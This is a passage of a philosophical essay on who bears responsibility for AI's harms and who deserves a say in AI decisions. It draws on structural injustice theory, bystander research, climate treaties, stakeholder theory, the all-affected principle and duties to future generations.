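Gunnemyr thinks Young is wrong about why people have a duty at all. Activists who protest against the trade in rhino horn don't usually buy any, but they don't seem mistaken in thinking they should do something about it. He also imagines scientists who have lived for years without contact with the world economy and who invent something that would greatly improve garment workers' lives without much burden on anyone. They seem to have a duty to share it, although they play no part in the industry.

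McKeown answers that everyone in the world economy is connected to all the injustices within it. This covers the activists but not the scientists. It also has the odd consequence that buying a loaf of bread would make a shopper responsible for forced labour on the other side of the world, in an industry unrelated to bread.

Taking part in an unjust process is also not enough to give someone a duty to reform it. Young children take part in the clothing industry by wearing clothes, but nobody thinks they have this duty. Adults take part in so many unjust processes that no one could challenge them all in a lifetime.

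Gunnemyr proposes that the duty comes from other facts that are usually true of people who take part. These people may have helped cause the injustice, be to blame for it, benefit from it, be able to reduce it without unreasonable burden, or have ties to those who suffer. He also finds a tension in Young's view. Her four features all concern what a person can do, so ability largely determines how someone should act, yet she thinks it doesn't affect who must act.

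His list seems better suited to AI than Young's single condition. It explains why a university mathematician who has never worked with language models should speak up if she discovers how to detect a dangerous fault in them. It also shows that the parties in the call-centre case have duties for different reasons. The bank helped cause the job losses and benefits from them, while the regulator has a duty mainly because it can help. Young's four features are still useful for working out what each party should do.

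### When failure to act deserves blame

Young held that people who ignore this kind of responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. Martha Nussbaum disagrees in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Suppose the bank's directors learn in January that hundreds of former employees cannot find work and that the bank could easily help, but by December they have done nothing. If their responsibility concerns only the future, they have the same duty in December as in January, and their eleven months of inaction never count against them.

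Nussbaum is surely right that delay can become blameworthy. Gunnemyr points out that Young could accept this without giving up much. A new chief executive is not at fault for a financial crisis she inherits, but we can blame her if she ignores it. Similarly, someone can acquire a duty without being at fault and later be blameworthy for neglecting it.

McKeown thinks Young is also too lenient about the past. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. An injustice is pure if nobody has the power to change it, avoidable if powerful agents could change it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going because they gain from it. On this view, Young's blameless responsibility suits ordinary people, but powerful agents can be to blame for avoidable and deliberate injustices. A company that hides its data workers to protect its reputation,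 as Buddeberg describes, is hard to place in the pure category.

Allen (2008) raises a different objection, that Young tends to equate power with oppression and domination, and so lacks a satisfactory account of how individuals and groups become more powerful. This matters for the displaced worker, whose best hope may be to gain power by organising with others.

### Does shared responsibility become nobody's?

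In *Collective Responsibility*, a lecture from 1968, Hannah Arendt recalled that Germans declared after the war that they were all guilty. She thought this sounded noble but mostly helped the people who really were guilty, because if everyone is guilty, nobody is. In her view guilt is always personal, but people share political responsibility for what their community does in their name, and can escape it only by leaving the community. Young kept this distinction between guilt and political responsibility but, according to Gunnemyr, based responsibility on taking part in unjust processes rather than on living under a common constitution.

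Arendt is therefore warning against collective guilt, and Young can agree with her. But people rarely separate guilt from duty when they talk about responsibility, and companies can take advantage of this. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that the company's public statements emphasised consumers' demand for energy, which shifted responsibility for global warming away from the industry that supplied the fuel. An AI company could similarly say that society must learn to cope with false information, without mentioning its own decision to release a tool that produces it.

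When a company says that responsibility is shared, a useful test is whether it names its own tasks. Amazon's cloud computing business publishes a "shared responsibility model", under which Amazon protects the data centres and customers control who has access to their data. Customers may think this division is unfair, but they can see what Amazon has promised to do.

There is also experimental evidence that people do less when others could act. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Some students thought only they could hear it, while others thought one or four other people could too. The students could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

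The table gives the share of students who went for help before the seizure ended. The last column is a calculation from their results. If each of *n* listeners independently helps with probability *p*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Listeners, including the student | Students who helped | Chance that at least one listener would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
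| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help would have been almost the same because more people might have helped. Two of the three conditions had only 13 students each, so the close match is partly luck.

Later research supports the bystander effect, but its findings are less bleak. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The bystander-effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. People helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely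 to intervene when more people were present.

Whether dilution matters for AI therefore depends on how many people need to act. If one employee can reveal a hidden danger, a large staff may be an advantage even if each member is more hesitant. But Young's duties require people to act together. If the seizure victim had needed all five listeners, his chance of getting help would have been about 0.3% by the same calculation. The comparison is limited because these studies lasted minutes and mostly involved strangers, while companies and governments have years to organise and can assign people specific jobs.

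That is also the best reply to the dilution objection. Telling everyone that they are responsible for AI would probably let most people wait for someone else to act. The call-centre table is less likely to have this effect because it gives the bank a task clearly distinct from the regulator's. The bank can also be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so it cannot excuse itself by pointing to the developer.

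### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate law is a large-scale attempt to share a duty without leaving it vague. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, countries agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The Rio Declaration of the same year gives two reasons why developed countries should do more: they put more pressure on the environment, and they have more money and technology. These match two of Gunnemyr's grounds, causing a problem and being able to reduce it.

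The convention applied the principle by listing which countries had which duties. All countries had to report their emissions and make plans to limit them. Industrialised countries, including the former communist states of Europe, had to take the lead in cutting emissions, and a shorter list of wealthy countries also had to give developing countries financial help. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding targets for the industrialised countries but none for developing countries such as China and India. The targets averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012.

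The countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol largely did what they had promised. Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that participated fully had complied, though nine had emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits from elsewhere. The collapse of industry in former communist countries in the 1990s accounted for some of this success. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because its large competitors had no targets, and Canada withdrew. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, and China, which had no target, became the largest emitter.

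The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities but let each country set its own target. Differentiation made it easier for countries to agree, and nearly all of them joined, but their targets together are too weak to meet the agreement's temperature goals. Rich countries had promised developing ones 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 but, according to the OECD, first reached that sum in 2022.

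Parts of this approach would work well for AI. Countries that host frontier developers could pay more towards safety research, and help other countries test models and retrain workers. All countries could share a duty to report serious incidents. The lists would need frequent revision, since DeepSeek, founded in 2023, was among the world's best-known AI developers by early 2025. Governments would also have to pass the duties on to companies, because companies make most of the important decisions.

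Each party's share of responsibility would be harder to measure for AI's harms than for emissions, which governments can count in tonnes, because AI's harms have no common unit. The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a rough guide. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and its developer then has extra duties. This threshold is easy to check, but it does not account for how people use the model, and better methods may produce equally dangerous models with less computing power.

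Exemptions are also riskier for AI than for climate change. A poor country that burns more coal adds a little to a global total, and larger cuts elsewhere can make up for it. But if one country lets a developer release a model that can help people make biological weapons, extra caution elsewhere may not prevent the harm. For dangers like this, the Montreal Protocol on CFCs is a better precedent than Kyoto. It eventually required every country to phase out the same chemicals, but it gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years, and richer countries paid into a fund to help with the cost. The parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A similar AI treaty could set the same minimum safety rules for every developer of highly capable models and vary only who pays for inspections, training and equipment. Extra time would make sense for countries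 that have no such developers yet, but not for a company about to release a dangerous model.

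## What gives a person a stake in an AI decision?

A treaty that divided up duties over AI would not settle who should help decide what developers may build and release. Business ethicists have asked which people a company's managers should take into account, and political theorists have asked who should have a say in a decision.

### Stakeholders in business ethics

The broad definition of a stakeholder comes from R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), which includes anyone who can affect what an organisation does or is affected by it. These can be different people. A chip supplier can stop a frontier developer from training its next model, while a translator who loses work to that model may have no influence on the company. Freeman was advising managers, who need to plan for both groups.

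Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston (1995), in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, pointed out that the definition confuses having influence over a company with having a stake in it. The news media can influence a company without having a stake in it, and job applicants have a stake but no influence. Donaldson and Preston also distinguished treating stakeholders well as a means to profit from doing so because their interests matter for their own sake.

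The two reasons lead to different conclusions when considerate treatment costs a company more than it earns. The diabetic woman whose chatbot told her to wait lived in a country where the company that made it had no staff or property. She can hardly sue the company and may never pay for its product, so it has little reason to care about her if she matters only as a means. But if she matters for her own sake, the company owes her as much care as it owes a customer in California. Donaldson and Preston thought that stakeholder theory rests on the second reason.

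In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers give a claim more attention the more of three features they see in it: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the claimant's ability to make the company do something it would not otherwise do. A claim is legitimate if it is proper by society's standards, and urgent if it matters a great deal to the claimant and cannot wait.

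Suppose that a frontier developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can block the release and must decide this week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| A cloud company that supplies the computers and is happy with any date | Yes | Yes | No | Dominant |
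| A hospital whose old software attackers could soon break into | No | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
| Hackers who will publish stolen files unless the developer pays | Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous |
| A villager whose electricity supplier might suffer an attack one day | No | Yes | No | Discretionary |

The hackers and the hospital each have two features, so the test predicts that they will get about the same attention. That prediction may be accurate, but it is hard to defend as a moral ranking. Mitchell and his colleagues noted that people with legitimate and urgent claims but no power depend on others to act for them, as local residents did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. The hospital's position would improve at once if the regulator took up its case. The villager, who is in the same position as most of humanity, ranks near the bottom.

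Critics object that a term covering everyone cannot guide a decision. On Freeman's definition, almost everyone has a stake in a widely used model, so a manager who identifies the stakeholders still doesn't know what to do. The reply is that stakes differ in size and kind. After a model's release, a hospital's patients could die, a rival company could lose sales, and a student might get better help with her homework. These differences could justify warning the hospital privately weeks before the release and notifying everyone else publicly.

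A manager can make all of these comparisons without talking to anyone. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, thinks this is where stakeholder theory falls short. In her view, managers need to hear from the distant people a decision will affect, and sometimes to share the decision with them, instead of only imagining the effects.

### From Roman guardians to a worldwide vote

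In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the maxim "what touches all must be approved by all" to Roman private law. It appears in the emperor Justinian's Code, in a passage about several guardians who manage the same child's affairs. Medieval lawyers applied it to politics, and Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to Parliament.

The modern all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is weaker than the Roman rule it comes from, which gave every guardian a veto.

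The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the all-affected principle to governments in 1970. Fung and Gray (2024) report in *The All-Affected Principle* that he thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

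Theorists hoped that the all-affected principle would solve the boundary problem, the problem of deciding who may take part in a vote. Suppose a town wants to vote on a data centre that would take water from a river, and it has to decide whether the villages downstream should vote too. If the town held a vote on that question, it would first have to decide whether the villagers could take part in that vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) describes this as an infinite regress. No group can settle its own membership by voting unless something other than a vote has already settled who may take part.

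Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, thinks we get absurd results if we accept the groups that history has given us as the ones who get a say. If democratic principles had no bearing on who belongs, it would have been a mistake to campaign on democratic grounds for votes for women, African Americans or Aboriginal Australians, and a country where only one person in a thousand could vote would be as democratic as any other.

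Goodin had given his own answer in 2007, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. He began by explaining why it seems natural for the people of one country to vote together. They live close together and share a history, so what some of them do usually affects the rest. But if that is the reason, what matters is who is affected, and that may include people outside the country.

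Giving a vote only to the people a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a charity has enough computing power to train one medical model, either for a disease found mainly in Peru or for one found mainly in Nepal. If it chooses the Peruvian disease, Peruvian patients get a new treatment and nothing changes in Nepal. Under this rule, only the Peruvians should have voted, but nobody could have known that until the vote was over, because only the Nepalese should have voted if the charity had chosen the other disease.

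Both groups had something at stake, because each could have gained a treatment or missed one. The principle should therefore cover everyone whom any of the options could affect. The choice of options also affects people. The charity could have used the same computers to study malaria in Ghana or forecast floods in Bangladesh, and people can lose a great deal when nobody puts their problem on the agenda. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Since almost any money, time or computing power could be used for something else, he concludes that in principle nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly every decision, anywhere in the world.

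He also argues that giving the vote to people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out, leaving the decision to the people it affects. Lagerspetz considers a case where a decision affects 1,000 voters and does not affect a million others. He objects that real people often vote on prejudices or trivial interests, which do not cancel out.

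The argument has a problem even if the million do vote at random. When a million people toss coins, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 1,000, the square root of a million. So if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, the random votes would still overturn their choice about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the random votes would overturn the majority's choice about four times in ten. The affected people could be sure of getting their choice only if the others didn't vote.

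Goodin accepts that a worldwide vote on everything is impossible and that we need a practical approximation. But Lagerspetz points out that we can't use the principle to work out what comes close. If eight billion people cannot vote on whether a company may release a model, it does not follow that 340 million Americans should, or that Californians should. Theorists wanted to use the principle to decide where to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading it implies only that there should be none.

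### The woman with four suitors

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all of them, but none of them should have a vote on it.

Most defenders of the all-affected principle say that it applies only within the limits of individual rights. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that the principle fails even with this limit. A university's choice of a new lecturer affects the candidates more than anyone, yet it would be absurd to let them vote. Even with the candidates excluded, the principle seems to favour a vote of the whole department over a small committee or one with outside experts, but not every university should have to decide that way. The right procedure depends on the university's purpose and on circumstances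 such as whether the department is so divided that a vote would end in deadlock.

On this view, being affected by a decision matters more to how it should be made than to who should make it. A woman who turns men down should be kind to them without giving them a vote. Sometimes the effects on people should count for even less. A hiring committee should treat candidates fairly, but it should not choose among them by who most needs the money.

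*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy have not explained what is wrong with being affected. A translation agency that loses customers to a better agency suffers a real loss, but perhaps nobody has wronged it.

Warren tries to meet these objections by counting only people's interests in developing their capacities and governing their own lives. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger their claim to be included. The suitors then have no claim, because giving them a vote would take away the woman's control of her own life. Not everyone needs a vote on everything, since people can also have a say by speaking at a hearing, bringing a case to court or having an organisation argue on their behalf. Warren's version is more workable than Goodin's, although people would certainly disagree about which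 interests are essential.

Nozick's example also leaves out that voters and lawmakers had already restricted the woman's choice. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, points out that when Nozick was writing, she could not have married another woman, and that life was hard for women who did not marry at all. Other people's decisions can also restrict choices about AI. A man may be free to refuse his bank's chatbot, but he has little real choice if every bank in his town has closed its branches.

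Carens also separates who should decide from what they may decide. A vote that includes all the right people can still approve an injustice. A law letting employers record their staff at home, for instance, would not become acceptable just because desperate workers had voted for it.

### Is a company like a marriage?

*Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward, 2024) describes the view of critics who extend Nozick's point from couples to groups. They argue that members of an association have a right to choose whom they associate with and what they do together, and that they would lose this right if every outsider they affected could vote. The philosopher Kit Wellman accepts that we have duties to people all over the world, but he thinks we can fulfil them without giving those people a vote.

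Hayward's own example shows that a boundary can deserve less respect than this suggests. In the early 1970s, lower courts approved a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools by including the mostly white suburbs. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1974, partly to protect local control of schools. But few Americans think of a school district as a community with its own character, and Michigan could easily have moved control to a higher level. The boundary mainly preserved the advantages of suburban residents.

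A frontier developer seems closer to the school district than to the marriage. It exists because the law allows people to set up companies, and its shareholders are legally protected from having to pay its debts. A legislature may therefore attach conditions to these privileges, such as a duty to consult. Freedom of association still gives the company good grounds for choosing its staff and setting its hours, but much weaker grounds for putting strangers in danger, which no couple has a right to do either.

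### Having a say because one must obey

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which everyone bound by a rule should have a say in making it. Lagerspetz finds it in Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, who argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle's great advantage is that we can usually tell in advance whom a law will bind.

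"Subjected" is ambiguous, however. According to *Who Should Decide?*, it can mean that someone forces us to act by threatening a penalty, or only that an authority addresses commands to us. Both senses cover some people we would not expect to vote, such as tourists, who must obey the road rules of the country they are visiting.

Warren objects that the all-subjected principle ignores some of the most important effects on people's lives. A state can pollute another country's air without giving anyone there an order. The principle gives an even odder result in AI law. The European Union's AI Act binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, so those companies' owners might have a better claim to a say in the Act than people in Kenya who could be harmed by a model that the Act failed to make safe.

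Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle is best treated as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. On this view, being bound by a law is one important way of being affected.

### Votes in proportion to what is at stake

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, propose weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. If her stake is *s* and all the stakes add up to *S*, her vote would count for *s*/*S* of the total.

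Angell and Huseby give an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two votes to one, and nobody gets what she cares about most. If votes are instead weighted by stake, and each person has a stake of 6 in her own proposal and 1 in each of the others, her vote on her own proposal counts for 6/8, or 75%, of the total, so all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby think this gives people more control over their own lives, and that equal votes are fair only when the stakes are about equal.

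One worry is that the rich would get more votes because they own more. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would avoid this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would adjust the weights according to how well off people are. Angell and Huseby reject both proposals, replying that a large sum of money is not always a large stake. A billionaire who could lose a tenth of her fortune on an AI company may have less at stake than a data worker who could lose the only job in her town. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

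Measuring the stakes is the harder problem. Gould notes that someone would have to decide how much each decision affected each person, and then someone would have to decide who made that judgement. This is the same regress as in the boundary problem. Powerful people would also have a good opportunity to skew the measurements in their own favour.

Gould instead argues that members of an organisation with shared goals, including the workers in a company, should have equal rights to run it together. She would give outsiders some input when a decision could seriously affect their ability to enjoy their basic human rights. That input may come through a public forum, a representative or, if outsiders have more to lose than the members, full participation. Her threshold still requires judgement, but it is much easier to apply than a separate weight for every person.

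### Three decisions

The principles give quite different answers for different AI decisions. In the first case, a hotel chain adopts a chatbot that assigns shifts and scores its staff. In the second, a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. In the third, a company trains a system it expects to become superintelligent.

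| Who should have a say? | Hotel chatbot | Published weights | Expected superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone actually affected | Staff, and some guests and job applicants | Nobody can tell until people use the model | Nearly everyone, if the company is right |
| Everyone possibly affected | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Everyone subjected | Staff, if an employer's orders count | At most, people bound by the licence | Nobody yet, unless future power counts |
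| People in proportion to their stakes | Mostly staff | Mostly those with most to fear or gain from it | Everyone, about equally if all lives are at risk |
| Members, and outsiders whose basic rights are at risk | Staff | Company staff, and outsiders if the model is dangerous | Nearly everyone |

In the hotel case, only Goodin's reading makes everyone a stakeholder, on the grounds that the chain could have spent the money on something else. That reading is implausible because it would also give the whole world a vote on how the hotel is furnished. The staff have by far the strongest claim. *The Arbitrariness of the AI-boss* uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. It argues that employers gain more of this power over workers when they hand recruitment, assessment and discipline to AI. A housekeeper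 who cannot find out why the chatbot cut her hours is subject to the hotel's authority in a way that a guest is not.

The hotel chain may also feel pressure to use such a chatbot if all its rivals do. Hayward argues that the all-affected principle misses effects of this kind because it applies to decisions, whereas the cause may be a pattern of behaviour that nobody decided on. Giving the staff a vote would then help only to a limited extent, and they might achieve more through an industry-wide union.

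Who has a stake in a decision to publish a model's weights depends on what the model can do. If it only summarises documents, the people with a serious stake are mostly its users and the company's competitors, and their interests hardly justify a say in the decision. If it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, even people who have never used a computer have a stake, and they would probably meet Gould's threshold for a claim to be heard. The company cannot withdraw the weights once other people have copied them, so anyone with a claim needs to be heard before publication.

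The all-subjected principle fails to give a say to the people whom a virus might kill, because publishing a model's weights does not command anyone to do anything. Nor does publication make AI democratic just by letting everyone use the model. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* distinguishes wider access to AI from a public voice in its design, use and regulation. Someone who downloads the weights gains access, but had no part in the decision to publish them.

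Under the all-affected principle, everyone has a stake in the decision to build superintelligence, even without Goodin's argument about possible agendas. Fung and Gray discuss a similar decision in Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Because some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, Fung and Gray argue that the principle entitles people everywhere to a say, not only the citizens of Texas or the United States. A company that expects to build AI far more capable than any human also expects to change the world at least that much.

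A company that predicts its AI system will transform everyone's life might be wrong. If the training run produces an ordinary product, far fewer people will have had much at stake. But people have to decide whether to go ahead before they know the result, so outsiders' claims must depend on what could reasonably be expected at the time. A company that has made this prediction to investors also can't easily dismiss those claims by saying that the project is its own affair.

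Nobody has to obey a system that is still in training, so on a strict reading the all-subjected principle gives no one a say. But a superintelligent system might give whoever controlled it enormous power over other people, or might hold such power itself. If we wait until people are subjected to that power, a vote may come too late to help them. Pettit's idea of freedom fits the case better, because someone can have arbitrary power over us before using it.

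Under the proportional principle, if the danger is that everyone could die, people have roughly equal stakes and their votes should have about the same weight. The stakes would still differ somewhat, because someone with an incurable disease might gain more than others from rapid medical progress, while a healthy child has more years to lose.

The idea that everyone has a stake supports a claim to be heard or represented, but it doesn't show that eight billion people should vote on a training run. Gould notes that each person's contribution to a worldwide decision would be minuscule, and Goodin's principle also covers people not yet born, who cannot vote. How institutions could meet that claim, and whether such a risk would be acceptable without everyone's consent, are separate questions.

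### Employees and outsiders

Even someone with a large stake may have no claim to an equal say in every company decision. Outsiders could have more control over AI in at least three ways. They could take part in research and design, sit on the bodies that oversee a company's AI work, or control the company through the laws of a democratic state.

There is a serious argument for denying non-employees equal power in the first two. It starts from four reasons for including someone in a self-governing group: the group's decisions affect her, she is subject to its authority, she feels solidarity with its members, or her inclusion would have good results. Only the first clearly applies to outsiders. Employees work under managers' orders and share a working life and often values, so their claim to run the company is stronger. The company can still ask outsiders to test a product or comment on a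 plan, as many do, without giving them the same authority as its staff.

The argument works well for ordinary products, but it rests on the number of reasons rather than their strength. A nurse from the diabetic woman's country might know, when nobody at the company does, that the model misinterprets how patients there describe their symptoms. Solidarity among employees can also be a drawback when they all want the product to succeed. And if a system could kill everyone, its engineers have no more to lose than anyone else, so the first reason might outweigh the other three.

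Supporters of the argument can reply that adding outsiders would not solve the main problem, which is that employees who worry about a product depend on its managers for their pay. If managers can ignore their own safety staff, they can ignore a visiting panel even more easily. Workers with power over the company, such as seats on its board, would be harder to ignore. Gould also wants workers to manage their companies, but with input from outsiders whose basic rights are at risk.

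But workers who own shares or take pride in their product may vote to release it too early, and their vote would make a dangerous decision look more legitimate. Power inside the company therefore needs to be combined with the third kind of control, in which a democratic state sets limits that neither managers nor workers can override. But such a state answers to its own citizens. If the United States controlled its frontier developers this way, about 4% of the world's people would set the limits for everyone, and Dahl's friend in Latin America would still have no vote.

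## Does "all of humanity" include people not yet born?

AI may affect people born in the next century more than anyone alive today. Unlike Dahl's friend in Latin America, they can't complain that they have no vote, and nobody can ask them what they want. Philosophers disagree about whether people who don't exist yet can have claims on us.

### Jonas on new powers and new duties

Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that earlier moral rules suited a world in which humans had little power. "Love thy neighbor" concerns people who are alive at the same time. Farmers and sailors seemed unable to permanently damage the land or sea, and nobody blamed them for the remote effects of well-meant acts. The effects of modern technology can reach the whole planet, build on one another and be irreversible.

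Jonas thought that responsibility must extend as far as power does. If people can now destroy the conditions of human life, they have a duty to preserve them. He proposed the rule that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He meant it mainly for public policy, because the effects he feared come from what whole societies do. The word "genuine" matters because he also worried about technology that would manage people's behavior, for example through drugs or electrodes. A future in which people survived but AI systems made all their decisions would probably break his rule too.

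He added that our power to act has outgrown our power to predict, so we have a duty to find out what our technology will do and, where we can't, a reason for restraint. This applies to a developer that cannot forecast what its next model will be able to do. It doesn't determine how much restraint is right, since delay also harms people now alive.

Jonas did not base the duty on the rights of future individuals. Someone who does not exist cannot claim anything or do anything for us in return. The journal Philosophy World Democracy quotes his conclusion that the duty must be "independent of any idea of a right". However, *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (Harper's, 2007) includes a passage in which he argues that later people, once they are alive, may accuse us of having spoiled the world for them by careless and avoidable acts. But if humanity died out, nobody would be left to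 accuse us, so rights cannot explain why there should be people at all.

Kant's test of whether everyone could consistently act in the same way doesn't explain this duty either, because Jonas saw no contradiction in wanting humanity to end. According to Julian Young's *Hans Jonas*, Jonas eventually based the duty on nature itself, which he thought strives towards conscious life. He concluded that we must never risk the existence of human life. His claim about nature is the weakest part of the argument, since many people don't believe that nature strives for anything, and if it did, we could still ask whether the result was good. People can accept the duty for other reasons, such as the value of what humans make and discover.

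Jonas also asked whether the living world has a moral claim of its own, but left the question open. Buddeberg agrees that our actions affect non-human nature, but she thinks we owe the justification for how we treat nature to one another, because only people can exchange reasons.

### Who would be born if AI developed more slowly?

Suppose governments choose between two policies. Under Fast, companies automate most work within ten years, and under Slow they take forty. The choice affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A small change in the time of conception brings together a different egg and sperm, producing a different child. After a century or so, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

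Now suppose that Fast makes people slightly richer for two generations but then leaves a few companies in control of nearly everything. Mara, born in 2120, has a hard life that is still worth living. Under Slow, the world of 2120 would have been much better, but she would never have been born. Like almost everyone else alive then, she can't complain that Fast made her worse off. Yet Fast still seems to be the wrong choice.

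This is Parfit's non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his example of a community that uses up its natural resources. The problem depends on the intuition that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. It does not arise for people who already exist, so a child who is five when governments choose Fast can be worse off at fifty because of that choice.

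David Boonin accepts that choices like Fast are not wrong. He thinks they seem wrong because hardship usually means that somebody has been made worse off, and we forget that in these cases nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who keep this exception clearly in mind still condemn such choices.

Many philosophers instead give up the intuition and compare how well people live under each policy, whoever they are. One way is to add up everyone's well-being, which can explain why Slow is better than Fast. But suppose one future has 10 billion people with a well-being of 80 each, and another has a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each. The totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion, so this theory implies that the second future is better, even though the lives in it are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Comparing averages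 avoids it, but implies that adding a very happy child makes the world worse if everyone else is even happier.

Another reply is that a choice can wrong someone without making her worse off. In an example from Gregory Kavka, a couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child who will become a rich man's slave. They seem to wrong the child, although without the contract that child would almost certainly never have existed. Perhaps everyone has a right to certain minimum conditions, and we wrong people if we knowingly bring about a world in which they lack those conditions. This reply helps Mara only if the minimum includes some control over the institutions that govern her. It also gives us no reason to improve later lives once they are all above the minimum.

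Some philosophers think the problem rests on a mistake about probability. Before governments chose, Mara herself was very unlikely to be born under either policy. So Fast may not have made her more likely to exist, but it made her prospects worse if she did. This reply doesn't work for every case. If a girl has a child at fourteen, she could not have had the same child by waiting ten years.

All these replies except Boonin's can explain why Fast is wrong, at least if Mara falls below the minimum. They differ much more over human extinction. A right to minimum conditions cannot explain why it would be bad if no later people existed, because nobody would be living below the minimum. If we add up well-being, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, since it also prevents all the good lives that would have followed. Jonas would also condemn extinction, but without counting lives.

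### Votes for the unborn

About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, births over the next 63 years will equal the present world population, and births over the next thousand years will outnumber it by about 16 to 1. If each of these future people had a vote now, the living would lose whenever their interests conflicted with those of later people. The same would happen to the people of 2200 once they were alive, because people still to come would outnumber them too. Every generation would have to save for later ones and could never use what earlier ones had saved.

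It is also unclear which possible people should have votes. Mara can exist only under Fast, and others can exist only under Slow. If they all voted for the policy that allowed them to be born, the policy that produced more people would win, however badly those people lived. Living representatives would have to cast the votes, and *Retour à Jonas* points out that no consultation can check what future people prefer, so those representatives would rule everyone else.

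Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise a similar difficulty in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They argue that some future AI systems could have moral claims, but software is easy to copy. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies might win an election.

Giving future people no weight is no better. Economists often come close to doing this when they discount later costs. At a rate of 1.4% a year, a loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $249,000 today, but at 5.5% it counts as about $4,700. Discounting makes sense if money invested now will grow or if later people will be richer, but a later birth date is a weaker reason to care less about someone.

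The interests of people not yet born can count even though they have no vote. The UN Secretary-General's report *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013) suggests that the living should not seek small gains that are very likely to cause large losses later, but that they need not give up benefits unless doing so can reasonably be expected to make a difference. It also suggests that the poorest should not have to make sacrifices for humanity's long-term good.

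### Trustees with a limited voice

Several countries have appointed officials or committees to look after future people's interests without giving them votes.

| Country | Body | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future (1993) | Study long-term trends and assess technology | It had a fairly limited, mostly advisory role |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Demand information from state agencies and comment on bills | Parliament disbanded it in 2007 |
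| Hungary | Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Investigate complaints, obtain information and enter property | Hungary merged it into a broader office in 2012 |
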